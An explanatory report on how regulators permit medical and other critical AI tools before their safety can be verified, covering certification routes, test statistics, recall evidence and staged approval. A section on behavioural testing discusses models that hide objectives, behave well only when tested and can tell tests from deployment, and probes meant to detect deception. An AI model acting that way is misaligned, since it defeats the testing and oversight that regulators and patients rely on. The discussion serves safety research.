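# How regulators govern AI in critical settings before its safety can be verified

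## What does it mean that an AI system's safety cannot yet be verified?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is used in critical settings such as hospitals, power grids, waterworks and vehicles, where a failure can injure people or cut off an essential service. Regulators in these fields usually require evidence of safety before they grant permission. For many AI systems, nobody can yet supply that evidence, but the systems are already in use. Regulators have therefore turned to partial permissions. They approve a narrow use and widen it in stages, set deadlines for missing evidence, require monitoring and human supervision, restrict where a system may act, and put duties on the companies that build the underlying models.

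Prof. Valmed is a German software tool that answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment. In March 2025 a notified body, one of the organisations that European governments authorise to certify medical devices, certified it in class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. The tool searches a closed library of 2.5 million medical documents, and a language model composes the answer. STAT's *Europe certified a medical LLM tool* (2025) reported that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. By August 2026 Deutsche Telekom was offering hospitals the tool for use inside their record systems, according to T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* (2026).

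The certifier of such a tool would like to know how often it gives an answer that would harm a patient if a doctor acted on it. That figure should hold in any hospital that buys the tool, for any question a doctor may type, and with whatever model is running that day. The notified body had a test of about 900 questions. The main measure was a "safety" index, and the second was user satisfaction with the answers (STAT, 2025). *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, a write-up by the consultancy Hardian Health, puts the safety index at 0.26 and describes that as a very low risk of harm, but it gives no scale, so a reader cannot convert the index into a rate of harmful answers. The founders told Hardian Health that they treat the OpenAI model as "software of unknown provenance", a standard term for a component whose development the device company cannot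 document.

The *developer* of a product is the organisation that builds it and places it on the market, here the company Prof. Valmed. OpenAI is the developer of the underlying model. A hospital that uses the tool is a *deployer*. The *intended use* is the developer's statement of what the product is for and who may use it. *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, a summary by the competitor iatroX, says the tool is intended to give people with medical training recommendations on diagnosis, treatment or monitoring, and never to be the sole basis for a decision.

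*Verification* means showing by accepted methods, to a stated level of confidence, that a system meets a stated safety requirement. One could in principle verify, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 of a tool's answers is harmful, but nobody can verify that the tool "is safe". *Premarket evidence* is what a developer must show before sale, such as the 900 questions. *Post-market monitoring* means collecting data on performance and harm once the product is in use, and acting on them. It is needed partly because of *drift*, a change in a system's performance over time caused by changes in its data, users or surroundings.

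### Why ordinary testing falls short

Software testing works well when engineers can describe the inputs and know the right output for each. The dosing part of UpDoc, an insulin app that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in December 2025, fits that description. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, while a language model handles the conversation with the patient, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. When the developer updates the app under its pre-approved plan, the software must pass 100% of its automated tests, keep the dosing logic deterministic and make no unit-conversion errors, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. These requirements suit dose calculations because the same readings and settings always give the same dose. The FDA published no comparable figure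 for the language model's conversations with patients.

Unlike the dosing algorithm, a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, because developers usually set it to choose words partly at random. A trivial change of wording can also alter the substance of the answer. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20% after minor changes of syntax. One good answer is therefore only one of those the model might give, so testers can ask the same question repeatedly. Prof. Valmed's team put hundreds of questions to the tool several times each. In a discussion paper of August 2026 on devices that use generative AI (models that compose text or images), the FDA suggests repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered inputs and long conversations, according to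 the fullest public account of the paper, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Repetition shows how stable the answers to the chosen questions are, but not how the model would answer other questions. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA concedes in the paper that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

Performance also varies by site, so a good result at one hospital is evidence about another only to the extent that the two are similar. Prof. Valmed's developer warns in its instructions that the answers draw on a limited set of guidelines and that recommendations may differ between jurisdictions. An answer that follows a German guideline can therefore be wrong in a British clinic. Patients differ too, and the FDA's proposed tests cover demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy.

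A medical device that uses generative AI can change after its premarket testing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of change that concern the FDA: the device maker may update or retrain its software, the model may keep changing in use, or the model's developer may update it. OpenAI, for example, sets the retirement dates for its models. On 14 October 2026 it gave notice that the remaining standard versions of GPT-4o would shut down for outside software on 14 January 2027, and it recommended a newer model, gpt-6-luna, as the replacement. The maker of a medical product still running on GPT-4o would have three months to switch, unless it could arrange dedicated capacity, and the answers tested before the product went on the market would all have come from the old model. According to Covington's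 *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's position is that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, whoever made the model inside it, so the device maker would be responsible for the work created by OpenAI's decision even though it had no part in making it.

A product can begin to fail after it is sold, even if nobody has modified it. Coleman (2025) points out in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that studies done before sale miss some failures because these come from small, gradual changes in the data or occur only irregularly.

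An engineer who cannot test every case might instead assess a system's safety from how it was built. Device makers can seldom do this with a model they rent, because they see little of its architecture, training methods or data. The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which model developers would describe their models to the agency in confidence, but the same paper acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose". Even full disclosure would leave gaps. The FDA wrote in 2024 that the datasets behind generative models are often so large that the models' developers typically cannot know everything in them. Mathematicians also cannot prove much about systems of this size. Levy and Perl describe exact proofs for a 300-neuron network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, and they put the practical limit for such methods at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than large language models have.

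### Rare failures and the rule of three

The failures that matter most in a hospital are often rare, and the rarer a failure is, the more cases it takes to rule it out. The arithmetic is short. Suppose a tool fails in a fraction *p* of cases, each independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After such a clean run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

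(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if a test of n independent cases finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 in n, with 95% confidence. If all 900 of Prof. Valmed's test answers had been harmless and the questions had been a random sample of those doctors ask, the notified body could have concluded that fewer than about one answer in 300 is harmful. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure.

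For a tool that handles 5,000 cases a quarter, one quarter without a failure brings the bound down to 6 in 10,000, and six such quarters bring it down to 1 in 10,000. If the developer replaces the model every quarter and the evidence about the old one does not carry over, the count restarts each time and the bound never falls below 6 in 10,000, however good the tool is.

Thirty thousand cases is the minimum, because it allows for no failures. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. A tool whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would get through 30,000 cases without a failure only one time in twenty. To have about a three in four chance of passing, a tool must fail one-tenth as often as the standard allows.

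The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, that the test cases resemble later use, and that someone recognises every failure. In a hospital, these assumptions tend to make the system look safer than it is. Thirty thousand questions from a few hundred doctors about the same common diseases provide less information than 30,000 unrelated ones. If reviewers catch only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n* and the requirement to 60,000 cases. The quarterly reset has the opposite effect, because a small update probably leaves most of a model's behaviour intact. A regulator may reasonably credit the new version with part of the old one's record, though someone has to justify how much.

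Six hospitals that pooled their cases would reach 30,000 in one quarter. But the pooled figure is an average, and where performance varies by site, a good average can hide one hospital at which the tool does badly. A developer could also put 30,000 questions to the tool in a laboratory, but somebody would have to mark the answers. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, favours having experts mark a sample and training another language model to mark the rest. When failures are rare, the marking model's own errors soon outnumber them. A model that wrongly faulted one good answer in twenty would raise 1,500 false alarms in 30,000. Doctors could recheck those, but nothing would flag the harmful answers that the model let through.

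Aviation has a far stricter target. For a critical function such as flight control, Levy and Perl give a limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. Certifiers instead rely largely on how engineers write the software, with each step traceable to a requirement. This works for code whose logic people can follow, but a large language model has no such logic.

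### What behavioural tests can support

All the tests described so far are behavioural, meaning that someone gives the system an input and judges the output. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no amount of such testing can verify some safety claims. They say governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and shows no early signs of slipping out of human control, and that its capacity for catastrophic harm has limits.

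A model that has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it is tested leaves the same test record as a model with no hidden objective. Because that record is equally likely in either case, it gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis, and a longer record of the same kind does not help. Under the rule of three, by contrast, each further test case without a failure tightens the bound on the failure rate a little. The possibility of such a model has some empirical support, since Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished test settings from real deployment.

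They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for measuring bias, for robustness to specified disturbances, and for showing that a model has some capability, since seeing the model do something proves that it can. Showing that it lacks a capability is harder, because the tester may not have found the right prompt. Tests can answer most of what a hospital needs to know about Prof. Valmed, such as how often it recommends a wrong dose for a patient with weak kidneys, or whether it does worse on clumsily worded questions. These are rates over a set of cases that people can describe, and tests can estimate them as closely as the number and choice of cases allow. The main limits are a shortage of cases and time. The argument about hidden objectives applies more strongly to systems that act on their own over long periods.

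One objection is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices have always worked with probabilities and reasoned safety arguments. Seth and Sankarapu answer that those regulators know the main ways the products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products are used. Their answer is persuasive for a general-purpose model, but less so for a tool with a closed library and a narrow intended use.

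Seth and Sankarapu propose using evidence from inside the model. One source is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real case. Outside evaluators also lack the access that probes require. And a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies deception. In that case, inspectors would be replacing one weak inference with another. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would combine probes with two other kinds of internal evidence, and would have lawmakers ask developers to substantiate narrower claims if independent checkers could not reproduce the results.

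The core logic of the argument holds, but its account of what governments demand is less secure, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of their 21 laws and frameworks against the original text and acknowledge that a developer may satisfy the letter of a statute with documents alone. They would substantially revise their position if behavioural evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release.

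### Unverified and unsafe

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" when outsiders cannot reproducibly check it or when the evidence does not support the conclusion, and they add that a fragile claim may well be true. Likewise, an unverified product may be safe, because "unverified" describes the evidence about the product rather than the product itself. Suppose a tool has handled 5,000 cases without a failure. Its true failure rate could be one in a million. It could also be 5 in 10,000, since a tool with that rate still has about an 8% chance of no failures in 5,000 cases. The same record is therefore consistent with two failure rates that differ by a factor of 500.

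Certification does not remove that uncertainty, though it can settle who is responsible if the system is wrong. STAT reported that Prof. Valmed's website bore a notice in 2025 saying the company took no responsibility for the accuracy of its medical advice. T-Systems states that responsibility for diagnosis and treatment always remains with the treating physician, which leaves the doctor responsible for any errors that 900 questions could not rule out.

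Keeping an unverified tool out of hospitals can also be risky, because doctors working without it make mistakes too. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. A government spokesperson quoted by MedTech Dive said the FDA had authorised no generative AI device by September 2026, a count that apparently excludes UpDoc. In its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency's page for the paper describes it as neither guidance nor a change of policy.

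## How did medical AI come into use with so little evidence?

US law allows most medical AI onto the market without a clinical trial. By September 2026 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Nearly all of them reached the market through a route in which the developer compares the new product with one already on sale. Other software reaches patients with no outside review, because it is classed as low-risk or because the law does not count it as a medical device.

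### The routes to market

The main US route to market for medical AI is called 510(k). The developer names an earlier device, the *predicate*, and shows that its product is "substantially equivalent". A product does not qualify if it has a new intended use, or if its technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. The predicate also determines the product's risk class and the kind of evidence the FDA expects, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*. That evidence can include clinical tests, but 510(k) does not require a prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them over time. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorised by the end of 2025 went through 510(k).

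The developer of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate to cite, so it files a De Novo request and must show directly that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA grants the request, its *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) lets competitors cite that device as a predicate and use 510(k). High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. Finding a predicate saves a developer time. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a study of 952 AI devices, found that the median review took 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for a De Novo request and 349 for a premarket approval.

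In Great Britain, the developer of a device in class I, the lowest-risk class, usually assesses the product itself, declares that it meets the rules and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Registration is not approval, and no outside body examines the evidence before sale. The British rules are based on a 1993 EU directive, written before most medical software existed, and they leave much software in class I. The EU has since moved most software that informs diagnosis or treatment into higher classes, which is why Prof. Valmed needed a notified body. Proposed British reforms would also move more software into higher classes.

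In 2016 Congress excluded five kinds of software from the US definition of a medical device. An FDA training session lists them as administrative support, wellness products, electronic patient records, the storage or display of data, and some clinical decision support. Decision-support software is excluded only if it does not analyse medical images or signals, it advises health professionals rather than patients, and those professionals can check the basis of each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions. It said it would not enforce the device rules against an otherwise qualifying tool that gives a single recommendation where only one is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency did not define that phrase.

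Developers of transcription tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, commonly treat them as administrative support. That description fits a tool that only writes down what the doctor said, but it applies less clearly to one that also suggests a diagnosis. General chatbots fall outside the rules for medical devices because the definition of a device depends on intended use. A company that sells a chatbot for general use and makes no medical claims for it does not have to show how well it answers medical questions, even if many people ask them.

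### How a gap passes from one device to the next

Suppose a company won clearance in 2018 for software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans, after testing it on 300 archived scans. In 2021 a rival cites that product as its predicate and reports similar accuracy on 300 scans of its own. In 2024 a third company cites the second product and gets similar results on images from a newer scanner. Each comparison may be sound, but none of the three companies has had to find out whether patients get treatment sooner or survive more often when a hospital uses such software. The first company didn't test this, and the other two only had to show that their products matched the one before.

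In practice, chains of predicates grow quickly. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) traced the main predicates of the AI devices cleared in 2024 in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Of 141 predicates, 137 had themselves come through 510(k), and 50 were not AI devices. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain adds four or five links in a decade.

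A device used under a clinician's direction can also support the clearance of one that people buy for themselves. *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization* describes how the prescription IntelliHab system served as the predicate for the over-the-counter Motive Knee Wrap, though neither is an AI product as such. FDA rules also don't stop a developer from citing a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled, according to Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

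### What evidence the cleared devices have

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public 510(k) summaries, read the registry entries, and searched PubMed, a database of medical papers. They found 34 registered trials and sorted them by primary endpoint, the result that a trial is mainly designed to measure. The primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 trials, and a measure of process, such as a department's efficiency, in three. The other three trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry on daily life.

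The count of three devices is probably too low. The search missed trials whose numbers did not appear in the FDA summaries, and the researchers could not open every summary. They also did not search systematically for unregistered studies. The count seems to leave out MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden of AI-supported mammogram reading, which the paper cites. MASAI used software that the FDA has also cleared, but the paper lists none of its 34 trials as taking place in a single country outside the United States. Even ten times as many devices would be about 2% of the 1,357 in the study. The researchers did not compare AI devices with ordinary ones, so they cannot tell whether AI devices have less trial evidence.

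Windecker and colleagues asked the less demanding question of whether public documents for the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 reported any clinical study of the device's performance. The documents reported a study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%), and did not mention whether there had been one for 180 (19.9%). Only 41 of the 505 studies (8.1%) were prospective without randomisation, and 12 (2.4%) were randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients the device is used on. Another 193 were retrospective, meaning the developer ran the software on old records or images. The documents gave no design for the other 259, just over half. About 6% of all 903 devices had a study that the documents identify as prospective or randomised.

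A retrospective study can show that software finds tumours on stored scans, but not what a busy radiologist does with the result. Readers of these summaries could also seldom check how well a device worked for particular groups, since only 28.7% of the studies reported results by sex and 23.2% by age.

### What recalls can tell

If thin evidence lets weak products through, devices without a clinical study should have a higher recall rate. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the same 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study (17 of 218), 2.6% of those with one (13 of 505) and 7.2% of those whose documents did not include this information (13 of 180).

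On these raw figures, a device without a study was three times as likely to be recalled. But the groups may differ in other ways, and some devices had been on sale for much longer than others. Ren and colleagues therefore fitted a survival model, which estimates how the chance of recall builds up over time. The probability that a manufacturer has recalled a device by time *t* is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/λ)^α · e^η)

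Here λ sets the time scale, α determines whether the risk rises or falls as a device ages, and η is a weighted sum of the device's characteristics. A characteristic with weight β has a *hazard ratio* of e^β. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, a device with that characteristic is twice as likely to be recalled as a similar device without it. With more than 30 candidate characteristics and only 43 recalls, an ordinary model would fit noise, so the researchers used a Bayesian method that pulls the hazard ratios of weak effects towards 1. They took reports of problems from the FDA's incident database and from safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries.

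| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware combined with software | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 |
| Problem reported in European notices only | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 |
| Reported problem concerned how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 |
| Report gave too little information to classify the problem | 3.09 | 0.90–12.87 |
| Problem reported in both European and US sources | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 |
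| Not eligible for review by an outside body | 1.67 | 0.86–5.05 |
| Radiology device | 1.52 | 0.84–5.20 |
| Documents do not say whether a clinical study took place | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 |
| Labelling problem | 0.55 | 0.06–1.37 |
| Not eligible to report malfunctions in summary form | 0.48 | 0.13–1.09 |
| Temperature problem | 0.45 | 0.03–1.26 |

A 95% credible interval is the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio, given the model and the data. Only the top two intervals exclude 1, the value at which a characteristic makes no difference. Ren and colleagues use a looser test, counting a characteristic as raising the risk if the model gives at least an 80% probability that its ratio is above 1. Missing information about clinical studies passes that test, though its interval runs from a slight reduction in risk to more than a threefold increase.

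The article's text gives no hazard ratio for devices known to have had no clinical study, but it does give predictions for a typical radiology device with no reported problems. The predicted chance of recall within a year is 3.7% with a study (interval 1.2 to 12.7%), 4.9% without one (1.6 to 16.8%) and 5.4% where the information is missing (1.6 to 19.2%). The first two predictions imply a hazard ratio of roughly 1.3, far below the threefold difference in the raw figures. Part of that drop comes from the method, which is deliberately cautious. Part may reflect hardware, since manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined hardware with software, against 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner can be recalled for a faulty part unrelated to its algorithm. If devices with hardware also lacked clinical studies more often, some of the difference in the raw figures would be due to faulty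 parts rather than missing studies.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger link in a slightly larger set of 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled. Devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware, which was the strongest factor in the later study. Neither study can show that running a clinical study would have prevented a recall, because companies that pay for clinical studies may also design and test their products more carefully.

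Recalls are a poor measure of harm. A manufacturer may recall a product over a label or a loose part that has hurt nobody, while a product that misses diagnoses may never be recalled because nobody connects the missed cases to the software. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investor pressure to launch early may explain this, but wider use and closer tracking of faults would also lead to more recalls. Their count also leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and a software company can fix many faults that way. Still, 109 of the 182 recalls they counted involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

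### The Epic sepsis model

Recall data cover only products on the FDA's list, which did not include one of the most widely used prediction tools in US hospitals. Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, released the tool in 2018 without FDA clearance, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. It warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by scoring each patient's risk every 15 minutes from their hospital record.

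Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the scores against what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They published the results in June 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

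At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the alarms were correct, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. In the cases the model did catch, doctors had often already acted. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. In a reply quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". That is a real benefit, but the model raised about 38 alarms for each such patient.

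The two sets of results differed mostly because sepsis was defined differently in each. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh of the Michigan team explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns partly to predict what doctors already suspect. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. No regulator had required Epic to settle the definition before hospitals began to rely on the scores.

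Epic replaced the model, though not only because of the study. The company said it had begun work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version, released in 2022, uses an international consensus definition of sepsis and lets each hospital tune the model on its own patients. That year, new FDA guidance listed sepsis predictors among the tools that should be regulated as devices, TechTarget reported.

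The first large independent test of the new version came four years later, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 74 and 87% of alarms were still false. The score needed to reach that 60% was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from one hospital could fail badly at another. The figures also somewhat overstate the model's performance because they leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site. The study excluded these patients because Epic advises against relying on scores that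 early. It did not measure whether fewer patients died. As of August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still ran the old one.

### Does every tool need a trial?

Defenders of the US system can answer that most cleared AI is unlike a sepsis alarm. The 510(k) route is for devices that are neither novel nor high-risk, and many listed products do modest work, such as removing noise from an image that a radiologist will read anyway. A trial that measured deaths would reveal little about such a product and would keep a useful one out of hospitals for years. The FDA also maintains that products on its list have had "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*.

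The arithmetic supports part of this reply. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that every device eventually go through an outcome trial with at least 2,000 patients. The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, so one year's products would need at least 662,000 trial participants. Many of the trials would still be too small, because a trial needs about 6,400 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 8%. The researchers acknowledge that a developer may have replaced the software by the time a trial ends. Their proposal partly answers the objection about delay, since the large trials would come after clearance and the study around the time of clearance would need only 500 patients.

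The claim of low risk is weaker, because the official risk classes are too broad to support it. All 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 were in class II, the middle of three, according to Almarie and colleagues. That class includes both software that cleans up images and software that sets the order in which radiologists read scans, where an error can delay treatment for a stroke. A regulator could ask for trials only where a wrong output is likely to change a patient's care and nobody would notice in time. Another option is for clearance to lapse unless the developer provides confirmatory data, as Lee and colleagues suggest. Hospitals could then use a product early, but its benefit would not stay untested indefinitely.

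## What can a regulator do when the evidence is missing?

A regulator that lacks evidence about an AI tool still has to decide whether people may use it. It can refuse permission until the developer proves the tool safe. It can permit limited use while somebody gathers evidence, or permit wide use and monitor the results. It can also leave the matter to liability law and the judgement of the professionals who use the tool. Each choice has serious defenders, who disagree mostly about how people discover a technology's harms and whether they can still stop its use by then.

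### Early control and late evidence

In a 1980 book on the social control of technology, David Collingridge of the University of Aston described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what it will do. Once its effects are plain, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. A hospital that has just installed a tool to draft discharge letters can switch it off in an afternoon. Five years later, the hospital may have let its typists go and rebuilt its record system around the tool. Collingridge recommended trial and error in small steps, with designs flexible enough that mistakes are easy to correct.

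Regulators can also apply the precautionary principle, which has a mild and a strict version. Under the mild version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage can justify cost-effective protection before the science is certain. The strict version forbids a new technology until its developer has shown that it is safe. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* describes this reversal of the burden of proof as a typical form of the principle. When evidence is missing, the technology stays banned, although it would be allowed if critics had to prove harm. Since no test can establish complete safety, the effect of the strict version depends on how much evidence the regulator accepts as proof.

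The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. These models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was concerned that society would lose control of a technology, and the report adds that a premature rule can also do lasting damage. More testing before release would only partly help, because test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap".

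The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, reached a similar view in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time governments have clear evidence, they may have lost the chance to act. The two statements are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio chaired the first project and co-chairs the UN panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Neither statement settles what a regulator should do about a particular hospital tool.

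### Refusing until there is proof

National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, wants a regulator to test and approve every new technology before sale and to monitor it afterwards. It calls this "the precautionary principle in action" and says developers and deployers should have to demonstrate safety. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* reports that the union also wants hospitals to stop using any AI tool that nobody has proved safe and equitable, and that few algorithms, if any, met that standard at the time. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* reports that the union does accept that AI could help its members.

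One reason to refuse is fairness, since patients carry the risk of an unproven tool while its developer earns the revenue and knows most about its faults. Another is that some changes are hard to reverse. In a statement to US senators, the union's Bonnie Castillo said that hospitals were using AI to replace registered nurses with cheaper staff who follow algorithmic instructions. If a hospital does that and the tool later proves harmful, it can switch the tool off but will still lack the nurses it replaced.

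European law leans towards precaution. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* contrasts the American reliance on continuing oversight with EU duties meant to "minimize uncertainty before market entry". But a precautionary system can still admit a product on limited evidence. A notified body certified Prof. Valmed under the EU's medical device rules after a test of about 900 questions.

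Refusing approval also harms people, though they are harder to identify. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, an article on drug regulation, weighs the harm of delay to current patients against the harm of a wrong approval to future patients. It also gives a reason for caution. Most of the drugs that Canadian and US regulators approved early, with conditions attached, later received low ratings for therapeutic value, and these drugs were more likely to have serious safety problems once on the market.

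### Permitting limited use

*Conditional approval* is permission that depends on continuing duties, such as limiting use or supplying further evidence. *Staged approval* is conditional approval that begins with narrow, supervised use and widens as evidence accumulates. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), makes the most developed theoretical case for widening in steps. They model a company that knows at least as much about its technology as the regulator does, and that either bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. Both sides learn from use and from the passage of time, but use risks spreading something harmful that nobody can take back, and waiting delays the benefits.

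The regulator in the model works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge, given only what it knows. It sets that level as a ceiling and revises it as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever else the company knows or learns. The ceiling stops a reckless company from expanding too far. Society does not lose if a company stays below the ceiling, because the company bears only part of the harm, and if it still prefers to wait, society has even more reason to. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), connects such adjustable ceilings with *regulatory sandboxes*, supervised programmes in which companies test products under relaxed or adapted rules.

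The theorem takes the regulator's sources of information as given. If an agency learns nothing from the first users, the ceiling it sets is no better than a guess.

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, apply a similar idea to hospitals. They would reject tools with little or no scientific justification and sort the rest by the risk of using them. A low-risk tool would go into standard use with monitoring and little human oversight. Riskier tools would count as "innovative" or "experimental" and would need closer supervision, ethics approval and stronger clinical evidence. Their example is an imaginary chatbot that explains surgery to patients and seeks their consent. The scheme does not require proof of safety at the start, since they accept that such proof may not exist yet.

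### Permitting wide use and watching for harm

Economists who recommend delay often assume that the risks will become clearer with time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while learning about its dangers. If the potential damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, society should adopt more powerful technologies more slowly.

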